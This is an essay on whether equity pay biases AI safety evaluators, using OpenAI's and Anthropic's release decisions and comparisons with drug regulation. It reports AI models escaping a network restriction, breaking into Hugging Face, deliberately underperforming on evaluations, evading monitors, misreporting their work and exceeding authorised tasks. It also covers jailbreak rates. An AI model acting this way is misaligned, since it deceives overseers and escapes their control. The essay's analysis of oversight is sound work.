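An unclear drug trial hasn't proved a benefit, so a researcher who wants approval has to turn an unclear result into a positive one. The SEC alleges that roughly this happened with simufilam's memory tests. A tester who wants a model released has an easier job if the release goes ahead unless someone proves the model is dangerous, because a short test with few attempts will leave the matter unclear. If the company must instead rule the danger out, the tester has to turn an unclear result into a definite claim that the model can't do something, which an outsider can refute with one demonstration.

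Medicine has long put this burden on companies for safety. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous, though she initially had doubts about the quality of the data and possible nerve damage. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so she kept asking for better evidence. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

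With AI models the rule has a weak point, because a weak test makes a model look safe. OpenAI accepts this in principle and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Taken literally, that means a low score could never rule out a capability. Yet the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model lacks a capability if its automated scores stay below preset levels, so in practice the strict burden applies only once scores have come back high. If weak tests had made Astra look harmless, OpenAI would never have reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion.

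As a partial remedy, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. OpenAI would then have less freedom to decide afterwards what its scores meant.

OpenAI applies the same burden on a smaller scale when it monitors models in training. In August it said that staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September a research model got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alert, staff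 were expected to pause the run within the first hour. Nothing suggests that money caused the delay, and people may just have been slow. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, and built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

### The second finding

The release of Astra depended on a second finding, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This finding left the company more room to lean towards release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse even at the lower High level. For Critical cyber capability, the framework contained no standard, only an instruction to halt until there was one.

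In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, since the chance of all eight failing is 0.915⁸, or about 0.49. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also runs classifiers that catch some of what gets through, so the true odds are probably much lower. But when OpenAI announced the figure, it named no refusal rate below which it would have held the model back, so even an evaluator who accepted every number couldn't tell whether 91.5% was enough.

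The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was also less settled than it first looked. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Mint reports that by the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. The tasks differed, so both results can be right, but they show how much a claim that a model stays within bounds can depend on the choice of test.

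OpenAI was frank about other unfavorable evidence. On the day of the release, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor. When instructed to, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The same document lists monitoring among the safeguards. A company bent on misreading evidence would have softened that passage. OpenAI reported the weakness and released the model anyway. That may have been a sound decision, but it rested on a judgment about acceptable risk that the finding did not determine.

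A release decision can be biased even when the risk finding behind it is perfect, as an example with invented figures shows. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose that a release could cause $200 billion of damage and that holding the model back would cost $2 billion. Counting everyone's losses, the company should hold it back if the probability of the damage is above 1%. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its shareholders would want to hold the model back only if the probability is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, two executives who agree about the danger can disagree about the release because one counts everyone's losses and the other counts only the shareholders'.

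Equity may not be the source of bias in this decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, requiring the final decision-maker to give up equity would change nothing, and he would still answer to investors and work with staff who own shares.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved and replaced

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example in OpenAI's favour, because both the finding and the decision went against a planned launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite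 meet the bar". According to Mint, it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest threshold for cyberattacks. It then held back the next model because of how that model behaved, although no capability threshold required it to.

OpenAI gave up little, however. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI upgraded its cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference that week, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* recounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The shelved model was due in October, so OpenAI went without an upgraded Astra for between two and seven weeks.

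A manager who cared only about revenue might also have shelved the launch, because businesses don't want an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. Altman had also joined calls for a slower pace of development earlier that month. The decision still shows that OpenAI's safety staff could report an unwelcome result and have the leadership act on it. It is less clear whether they could do so if the product was good and only third parties were at risk.

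By November the Critical rating had become less remarkable. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cyber, including Sol, the everyday model available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. That was 11 weeks after OpenAI first gave any model the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Under the 2025 framework, that rating requires only tighter security and sets no condition on release. The safeguards may have improved enough to make such releases routine, but when a rating no longer blocks a sale, staff have little reason to resist giving it, and their willingness to give it is weaker evidence of their impartiality.

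OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, says that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Outside groups had started their first embedded assessments at OpenAI only that week, too late to influence the September decisions.

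### Dangers that nobody announced

All the findings so far are ones that OpenAI chose to publish. If its staff had missed a danger, or persuaded themselves it wasn't real, the public would have seen an ordinary launch and a reassuring system card. Outsiders can't tell how often this has happened, so they can't work out how often the company judges risks correctly.

Announcing a danger is weaker evidence of impartiality when the danger is obvious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unbiased company announces 95% of blatant dangers and 80% of borderline ones, while a biased company announces 90% and 20%. The unbiased company is then only about 1.06 times as likely to announce a blatant danger, but four times as likely to announce a borderline one. By September, when there were working attacks on a browser and an operating system, the danger from Astra's abilities was close to blatant.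 The August statement is better evidence of impartiality, because the tests were still preliminary and OpenAI could have waited. But it came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when getting caught hiding a second problem would have been ruinous.

The public learned about the break-in because the victim noticed it, which shows how an incident can reveal a capability that ratings don't convey. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had rated no model above High at that point. One flaw at one company doesn't prove that the High rating was wrong, because a Critical rating requires success against many hardened systems.

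OpenAI could look for missed dangers without waiting for someone to be harmed by having people who took no part in the original risk ratings retest its old models with today's methods. If the new testers often raised the ratings and hardly ever lowered them, the original tests were probably too weak or their results were read too generously. The retests wouldn't show whether equity caused the error, but they would give the first estimate of its size.

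### Release with restrictions

The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who might become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but the restrictions allowed people who could use it safely to benefit from it.

OpenAI's release of Astra followed similar reasoning. The model went first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features, and a programme for defensive security work, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Selling a product after finding it dangerous isn't suspicious in itself, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI can also switch off a model on its own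 servers within hours, whereas a drug company can't do the same with pills already in people's homes.

OpenAI sets its own restrictions and can loosen them alone, whereas the manufacturer of thalidomide needed the FDA's agreement. At the launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce this. Paying customers will complain about every needless interruption, but the people a cyberattack might hurt won't know that a safeguard has changed. Restrictions also replace one yes-or-no decision with many small ones, such as who counts as a defender, how many false alarms are too many, and when to give more people access. OpenAI publishes a definition of Critical but no comparable definitions for these choices, and each choice is probably too small for an outsider to notice if it favours revenue.

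## Anthropic's stock market listing and the value of a safety finding

Employees throughout Anthropic own shares in the company. On 18 November 2026 it sold stock to the public at $83 a share in an initial public offering (IPO), and trading began the next day. Employees used to learn the value of their shares every few months, when new investors came in, but now they can watch it change by the minute. The listing also lets outsiders estimate, very roughly, how much an unwelcome safety finding would cost the employee who makes it.

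### What the staff own

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of nearly $44 million each. This excludes the seven co-founders, who have nearly $20 billion each. According to company filings cited by Mint (2026), employees had 1.77 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than a billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the holder has met conditions such as staying for a set time. An option is worth the share price minus the exercise price, so the options were worth 1.77 billion × $80.09, or about $142 billion. The other $90 billion corresponds to about 1.09 billion stock units at $83 each.

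These are values on paper. Some of the equity hasn't vested, so the employee doesn't own it yet and would normally lose it by leaving. Tax will take a large part of whatever she sells. Some of the options may belong to former employees, so dividing the total by the current headcount could make the average too high. But the total also seems to omit shares that staff already own because they exercised options earlier, which would make the average too low.

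The $44 million average is a poor guide to what any particular employee has, and the typical employee probably has far less. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) relays a CNBC report that at least 400 early hires have stakes worth $100 million or more. Anthropic had only 940 employees at the end of 2024 (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*), so at least 82% of the present staff joined later, when the shares were already worth more. Options on $1 million of stock granted in 2024 are now worth about $66 million on average, once they vest. But the stock units that the board granted after June 2026 were worth about $64 each at the time, going by figures in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), so they had gained only about 30% by the IPO.

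When bad news lowers the share price, an employee with old options loses almost exactly as a shareholder does. With an exercise price of $2.91, a 2% fall in the shares takes 2.07% off the value of the average option. Options can encourage gambling, because the holder gains when the share price rises above the exercise price and loses nothing more once it falls below, but this hardly applies when the exercise price is so low.

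### When they can sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. Another 35% becomes available after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, Mint explains, most staff will need a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before selling, twice the minimum that the SEC requires. Companies have generally reserved such restrictions for senior executives. (Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a more finely staggered schedule in the prospectus, which also covers former employees and some other early shareholders.)

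The rules reduce the risk of insider trading. Under such a plan, an evaluator who discovers that a model is dangerous can't sell shares before reporting the danger. The rules may also help safety work a little, because executives can speak more openly to staff who can't trade on what they hear.

But someone who can't sell also can't avoid the loss if her own finding lowers the share price. A brief fall costs her nothing if the price recovers before her next planned sale, but the same fall shortly before a selling window is much worse for her. The rules therefore remove the temptation to sell before reporting, but not the temptation to delay the report or make it less clear.

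### Shares promised to charity

Anthropic encourages staff to give shares away by matching their pledges. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff take part, and cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's match would come to about $53 billion at $95 a share.

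Whether giving shares away weakens the financial motive depends on how much the donor cares about the recipients. For example, an early employee with $100 of vested shares who pledges the maximum keeps $50, and her chosen charities get $50 from her and $150 from Anthropic. All of it is in stock, so a 2% fall in the share price costs her $1 and the charities $4.

Let *w* be the value she puts on a dollar for her charities, compared with a dollar for herself. Her exposure to the share price is then 0.5 + 2*w* times what it would be if she kept everything. If she doesn't care about the charities at all, the scheme halves her exposure. If she values their dollars as much as her own, it multiplies her exposure by 2.5. Her exposure is unchanged at a *w* of only 0.25. (For later hires, the multiple is 0.75 + 0.5*w*, and the break-even point is 0.5.) People who volunteer to give away half their shares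 probably have a fairly high *w*, so the scheme may well strengthen the motive it appears to weaken, though such people would presumably also care about strangers a dangerous model might hurt.

This exposure ends when the charity sells the shares, which may take a while. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until the spring. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, again citing TechCrunch, says the money will probably go to organisations associated with AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement seeking the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Some of the groups best placed to criticise Anthropic's safety judgments would then also gain from a high share price.

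The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, that 80% would have been worth a combined $112 billion. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

### The cost of one adverse judgment

Suppose that an evaluator has to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and that a yes would delay its release. Her private cost from saying yes is roughly

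*C* = *E* × *d* × *p*

where *E* is the value of her stake, *d* is the lasting fall in the company's value that the delay would cause, and *p* is the chance that her judgment changes the decision. With a stake of $44 million, a fall of 2% and a judgment that is certain to be decisive, she loses $880,000.

The 2% figure is invented but not absurd. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by ten weeks lowers their present value by about 2%. The other inputs in this table are also illustrative, except for the average stake.

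| Who makes the judgment | Stake | Fall in value | Chance that it decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI employee with the average stake, decisive | $44 million | 2% | 100% | $880,000 |
| The same employee, one voice among many | $44 million | 2% | 5% | $44,000 |
| Early hire, one voice among many | $100 million | 2% | 5% | $100,000 |
| Recent hire, one voice among many | $2 million | 2% | 5% | $2,000 |
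| Investigator, one-drug company, decisive | $50,000 | 80% | 100% | $40,000 |
| Investigator at one of many trial sites | $50,000 | 80% | 5% | $2,000 |

The investigator's $50,000 is about the level above which the FDA requires disclosure of shares in a listed sponsor. An 80% fall is close to the drop in Cassava's share price on the day the company announced that simufilam had missed its endpoint.

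The formula multiplies its inputs, so the ones that could vary the most matter most. Stakes differ enormously between employees, but each employee knows her own. The chance of being decisive may be close to 100% for an officer who approves the risk assessment and well under 1% for a junior tester whose result is one of dozens. The fall in value is the hardest to estimate, because an adverse finding might not lower the share price at all.

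How far a company's share price falls depends on how much of its value rests on one product. Nearly all of Cassava's value did. If a drug makes up 5% of a large company's value and a failed trial destroys 80% of the drug's worth, the company loses only 4% of its value, and the decisive investigator's loss shrinks from $40,000 to $2,000. Anthropic looks more like the large company, since it sells several models and can keep selling old ones while it holds back a new one. But its models are less independent of one another than a drug company's products. A finding that a safeguard fails, or that a model can deceive its testers, may also count against later models.

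It may also be better to measure the losses as a percentage of each person's wealth than in dollars. Suppose the investigator is worth $1 million and the evaluator's $44 million is everything she has. In the decisive cases, he loses 4% of his wealth and she loses 2%. If the hurt from a loss depends on the fraction of wealth lost, as economists often assume, he has the stronger motive to shade his judgment, even though her loss in dollars is 22 times his. Someone who has just sold several million dollars' worth of shares may also feel freer to say unwelcome things.

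The formula omits one cost that could easily exceed the rest. An evaluator who makes herself unpopular may have to leave and lose her unvested equity. If half of a $44 million stake is unvested and an awkward finding raises her chance of leaving early by 4 percentage points, the expected loss is again $880,000. She could lose this equity even if the share price didn't move and her finding changed nothing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has punished anyone this way, but an employee may still worry about it, whereas a hospital investigator with ordinary shares in a sponsor doesn't have to.

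As in the Gelsinger trial, the shares also give their holder a reason to fear a disaster. If a disaster would halve the company's value, and a delay that prevented it would lower that value by 2%, the delay is in her financial interest once she puts the chance of disaster without it above 4%.

### Does a warning lower the share price?

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. HuffPost Greece (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the shares were up 8%, at $99, but that was a midday price. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An employee with the average stake gained more than $7 million on paper.

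The rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't show that investors reward delays. Much of the news was old. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model. Investors also had another reason to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the price had risen about 11% on the previous trading day and was up more than 3% before the market opened on the 30th.

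The share price also moved sharply for many reasons. It fell 8.5% on the second day of trading. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) records a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, up 8.3% that day. If ordinary daily moves have a standard deviation of 8%, the average move over *n* announcements has a standard error of 8%/√*n*. To detect a 2% effect at two standard errors, a researcher would need 64 comparable announcements, and Anthropic has made one.

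And the announcement wasn't an adverse finding. Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also describes much in Amodei's essay that might please a shareholder. Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A delay hurts a company less when its competitors must wait too.

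A less respectable reason a warning may raise the share price is that it advertises the product. A model that can break into a hardened operating system can presumably do much other valuable work. Tech Trenches treats Anthropic's talk of danger as a familiar sales pitch and says investors did not see six weeks as a cost. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, reports a related suspicion that AI leaders stress the risks to look like the only people who can manage them. She calls this interpretation cynical, and it concerns influence over regulators more than share prices.

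The best example for the advertising theory is Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model after tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Investors paid $58.90 a share for the company in May, up from $25.91 in February, according to Protos. But Anthropic's business was also growing very fast, so investors may have paid for the growth and ignored the warning. Eight days before its IPO, Anthropic also declared that its research threshold had been met, and it still sold the shares above the planned price range. In both cases, it is unknown what investors would have paid without the warning.

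One objection is that a long halt would cost far more than a warning could earn. The prospectus said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Even a short delay can use up a lead. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it felt it was ahead. The company might have found that decision much harder if it had been behind.

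Both sides can be right, because the effect on the share price depends on what follows the finding. Suppose a warning makes investors value the company's technology 3% more highly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a six-week delay in all its profits lowers their value by about 1%, so the shares rise by 2% and the employee with the average stake gains $880,000. A year's halt lowers the value by about 9% through discounting alone. If rivals also take a fifth of Anthropic's future business during that year, the total loss is 27%, and even after the 3% gain she is almost $11 million worse off.

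If that is roughly how investors think, equity gives staff little reason to hide a dangerous capability that will lead only to restricted access and a few weeks' wait, but a strong reason to avoid any finding that would stop sales for a year. Staff also have less reason to hide a danger that makes the model look capable, such as an ability to carry out cyberattacks, than a failure with no such appeal, such as monitors that can't tell when the model is lying. An evaluator's record of announcing dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence that she would announce an embarrassing failure.

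A decision due in January 2027 may be more revealing than the one in November. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Soon afterwards, staff are due to be able to sell another 35% of their shares. For the average stake, that is about $15 million of stock at the offer price, so a 2% fall just before the sale would cost about $308,000. Extending the delay would therefore be better evidence of independence than the first delay was, provided that outsiders could confirm it had happened. Tech Trenches complains that, at present, only Anthropic's own documents show when training was supposed to start and when it does.

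### When every colleague is a shareholder

Company-wide equity leaves each evaluator with little sway over the value of her own shares, but everyone who might correct her has shares too. A hospital investigator who reads the evidence too kindly works alongside nurses, statisticians and ethics committee members, most of whom own none of the sponsor. At Anthropic the evaluator's manager, the internal critics of her draft and the officers who approve it all presumably gain from the same share price. Suppose that four people review a slanted finding in turn, and that each has a 50% chance of catching the slant. It gets past all four about 6% of the time. If their own stakes lower each reviewer's chance to 30%, it gets through 24% of the time. A fairly small effect on each person has made the error nearly four times as likely to survive. (The figures are invented, and real reviewers influence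 one another, which could make matters better or worse.)

Colleagues' equity can affect even an evaluator who owns none. If her finding lowers the company's value by 2%, the staff lose about $4.6 billion between them. She knows some of these people socially and may know how they planned to use the money, which could include matched donations to pay for malaria nets. A disclosure form that covered only her own shares would not record any of this.

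Some evidence suggests that wealth does not determine what Anthropic's staff say. Weinberg reports that some early employees, who are among those with the most to lose, signed a petition in July asking the US government to lead an effort to pace AI development. One was Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models. Signing was easier than reporting that their own company must stop, since the petition asked for a government-led effort and not for Anthropic to slow down alone. Still, people who cared only about their shares would have had little reason to sign.

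On the day of the listing, Amodei answered such worries by saying that the money made it easier for the company to do the right thing. He has a point. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and raised more than $100 billion in the offering and a private sale alongside it. A company with that much cash can survive a delay that might bankrupt a small drug developer. But the cash doesn't protect employees from a fall in the value of their shares.

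The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the most formal independence of anyone at the top of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect and remove a majority of the board. They could, in principle, back an evaluator whose finding is unwelcome to everyone else at the company. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees might ally to neutralise the trustees' control in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model. Dissolving the trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders entitled to vote. The trustees would also have to learn of the dispute in time, and most of what they know about a model comes from people who own shares.

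## The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

If shares give an evaluator a reason to misjudge a model, her employer could pay her in cash instead. Medicine mostly doesn't ban comparable shareholdings, though people who propose this by analogy with medicine might expect it to. The two main federal rules in the United States let clinical investigators own part of the sponsor, and neither restricts the shares that employees hold in their own company. A professional society came closest to imposing a ban.

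### What medicine's rules require

*Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), an FDA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that applies to sell a drug to report any stake that an outside investigator has in a private sponsor, and any stake above $50,000 in a listed one. Shares held by the investigator's spouse or dependent children count too. If the sponsor pays the investigator in shares for running the trial, the company must report the arrangement even if the shares are worth less than $50,000.

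The FDA then judges whether the stake could have biased the data. It considers whether the trial's design protects against bias, for example through blinding, objective endpoints, or many investigators, most of whom have no stake. It can audit the investigator's results, ask for a new analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

The rule only requires a sponsor to say which investigators are its employees, not to report their shares. It also generally excludes phase 1 tolerance studies, so it probably wouldn't have covered the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died.

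The Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, requires institutions to manage conflicts of interest in the research it funds, and its rule has a much lower threshold. Investigators must tell their institution about any equity in a private company, and about a listed company if their shares and a year's payments from it total more than $5,000. If the institution's officials decide that the interest could directly and significantly affect the research, they must write a management plan before the institution spends any of the grant. The plan can require the investigator to sell the shares, but it may instead bring in an independent monitor or give her other duties. If the institution misses a conflict, it must go back and check the research for bias.

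This rule exempts employees too. When the institution is a for-profit company, its researchers' shares in the company don't count as a significant financial interest. The rule would let an AI company that received such a grant give its evaluators any amount of its own stock.

The American Society of Gene Therapy forbade equity in guidelines it issued in 2000, after Gelsinger's death. In a letter quoted in Kaledin's *New Guidelines for Gene Therapy*, the society told members directly responsible for selecting patients, obtaining consent or managing care that they "must not have equity, stock options or comparable arrangements" in companies sponsoring the trial. The ban might not have applied to James Wilson, who by Penn's account didn't recruit or treat patients.

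Medicine offers no real precedent for taking shares away from employees. But its exemption for employees makes sense only because the FDA checks their work before anyone can buy the drug. An AI company that wants the same exemption for its evaluators would need a comparable check.

### The argument for cash

The proposal appeared on an online forum in 2024. According to the proposal, equity creates a conflict of interest for anyone whose job is to warn of risks, and AI companies could avoid this simply by paying risk evaluators in cash.

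Anthropic has enough cash that it could easily afford to pay its risk evaluators this way. In the discussion that followed the proposal, one participant guessed that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At those rates, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators with cash would cost about $28 million a year.

Equal pay is hard to define because equity can grow in value. An evaluator who had taken cash from Anthropic in 2024 would have missed the large gains her colleagues made on their shares. The prospect of missing such gains would put off some good candidates. It might also improve the choice of evaluators, since the people most willing to take cash are those who don't expect the shares to rise much.

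### Warnings that cost something

One participant, who had already made a similar proposal to people in the field, said the strongest objection they knew of was that a warning is more credible when the person giving it stands to lose money. If an evaluator with millions in shares says a model must not be released, her colleagues know she isn't saying it lightly.

This argument is good when an evaluator gives a warning, but poor when the evaluator stays silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator with shares warns about 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, while an evaluator paid in cash warns about 90% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones.

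| | Evaluator with shares | Cash-paid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 57% | 40% |
| Chance of danger after no alarm | 4.5% | 1.3% |

An alarm from an evaluator who holds shares is stronger evidence of danger than one from an evaluator paid in cash. But the shareholder misses four times as many dangers, so her silence is much less reassuring. The public has more reason to care about this second difference, because most of what AI companies publish about their models is reassurance.

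The objection also assumes that people can tell which warnings cost the evaluator money. Outsiders often can't, as the share price's response to Anthropic's delay showed. Many suspect that talk of danger is good for business, so they find an evaluator with no stake easier to believe. Inside the company, an evaluator who holds shares may be more credible, because she can tell her colleagues that the decision will hurt her as much as them.

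A related objection is that paying evaluators differently could weaken their colleagues' trust in them. Colleagues will feel some loyalty to evaluators who are ordinary employees, paid like everyone else, and may accept a costly decision from them more readily. They could come to see evaluators on separate terms as a rival faction.

Another participant disagreed, saying that in a sound process the evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company takes actions that it has preferably fixed in advance. The outcome shouldn't depend on how loyal she seems or how much she has lost. The person who had raised the objection agreed, but doubted that AI companies would have a sound process and thought the choice of pay should allow for that.

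The companies' present rules support this doubt, because their thresholds and safeguard standards still leave a lot to judgment. As long as evaluators have to rely so much on persuasion, their standing with colleagues matters. But drug companies obey the FDA because it can block their drugs, not because they feel loyal to its reviewers. Evaluators who could block a release would need their colleagues' goodwill much less, so the objection is partly an argument for giving them that power. The participant who described the objection still concluded that AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

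### Why Joe Carlsmith accepted the shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, explained publicly why he would accept equity when he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character. He agreed that shares create a real conflict, because they can bias an employee's reading of the evidence and make what is best for the shareholder differ from what is best for the world. He thought that refusing them would remove much of the problem.

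He still didn't want to turn down that much money lightly. He could donate it, but he also valued security, his family, the freedom to change careers and the ability to fund his own projects. He added that an employee without shares can have similar biases, because she may not want to risk her salary by causing trouble or annoying people. He planned to take the equity for now, try to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or the shares fell, and give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

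Carlsmith's reasons are weak arguments against the proposal itself. Refusing equity means a large pay cut unless the company offers cash in exchange, and he distinguished taking that cut from a policy of paying safety staff the same total in cash. He worried that lower pay for safety work would push researchers who care about both safety and money into making models more capable. Equal cash pay would largely avoid this.

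The weakness in Carlsmith's plan is that it postpones the decision. If his influence grows, he will probably own more shares by then, and they may bias his judgment of whether they are affecting him. He acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

Another Anthropic employee thought equity had much less influence. They had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. To them, friends, a prestigious job and even living in the San Francisco area seemed far more likely to distort judgment. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them.

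A survey of medical researchers gives slight support to the idea that people see the pull of money more easily in others than in themselves. *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Rochon, Sekeres and colleagues, 2011) is based on usable replies from 732 investigators in Canada. Of those who had witnessed a conflict in a colleague's research, 24% described personal financial incentives, such as equity in the company whose product was being tested, compared with 11% of those who had experienced a conflict themselves. But the 11% is only nine people, and a colleague's shares may be easier to notice than the pressure on him to recruit patients.

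The employee's argument about charity was better. Someone who wants her shares to fund good causes also has an interest in her colleagues' much larger pledges to the same causes. Giving up her own shares would leave nearly all of that charitable interest in Anthropic's success in place, so paying her in cash would do little about this motive either.

### People who gave up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He was ready to forfeit equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Getahun reported that OpenAI's exit terms threatened the vested equity of people who refused to sign. Sam Altman replied that the company had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. He also said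 former staff would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed, so Kokotajlo may have lost less than he expected.

The case shows how equity can influence people without affecting how they read the evidence. An employer that controls when staff can sell their shares, or whether they keep them, can make it expensive to speak. It can't easily do that with salary it has already paid. By August 2024 Kokotajlo was speaking publicly about the company, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his claim that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months.

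Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the race between AI companies could end in human extinction. He had been there for four months, and none of his equity would vest until he had been there for six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* treated the money Coxon lost as a reason to take him seriously, since a costly warning is thought to be more credible. Coxon himself emphasized instead that he had no stake left in Anthropic's success. An evaluator paid in cash could say the same without having lost anything. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

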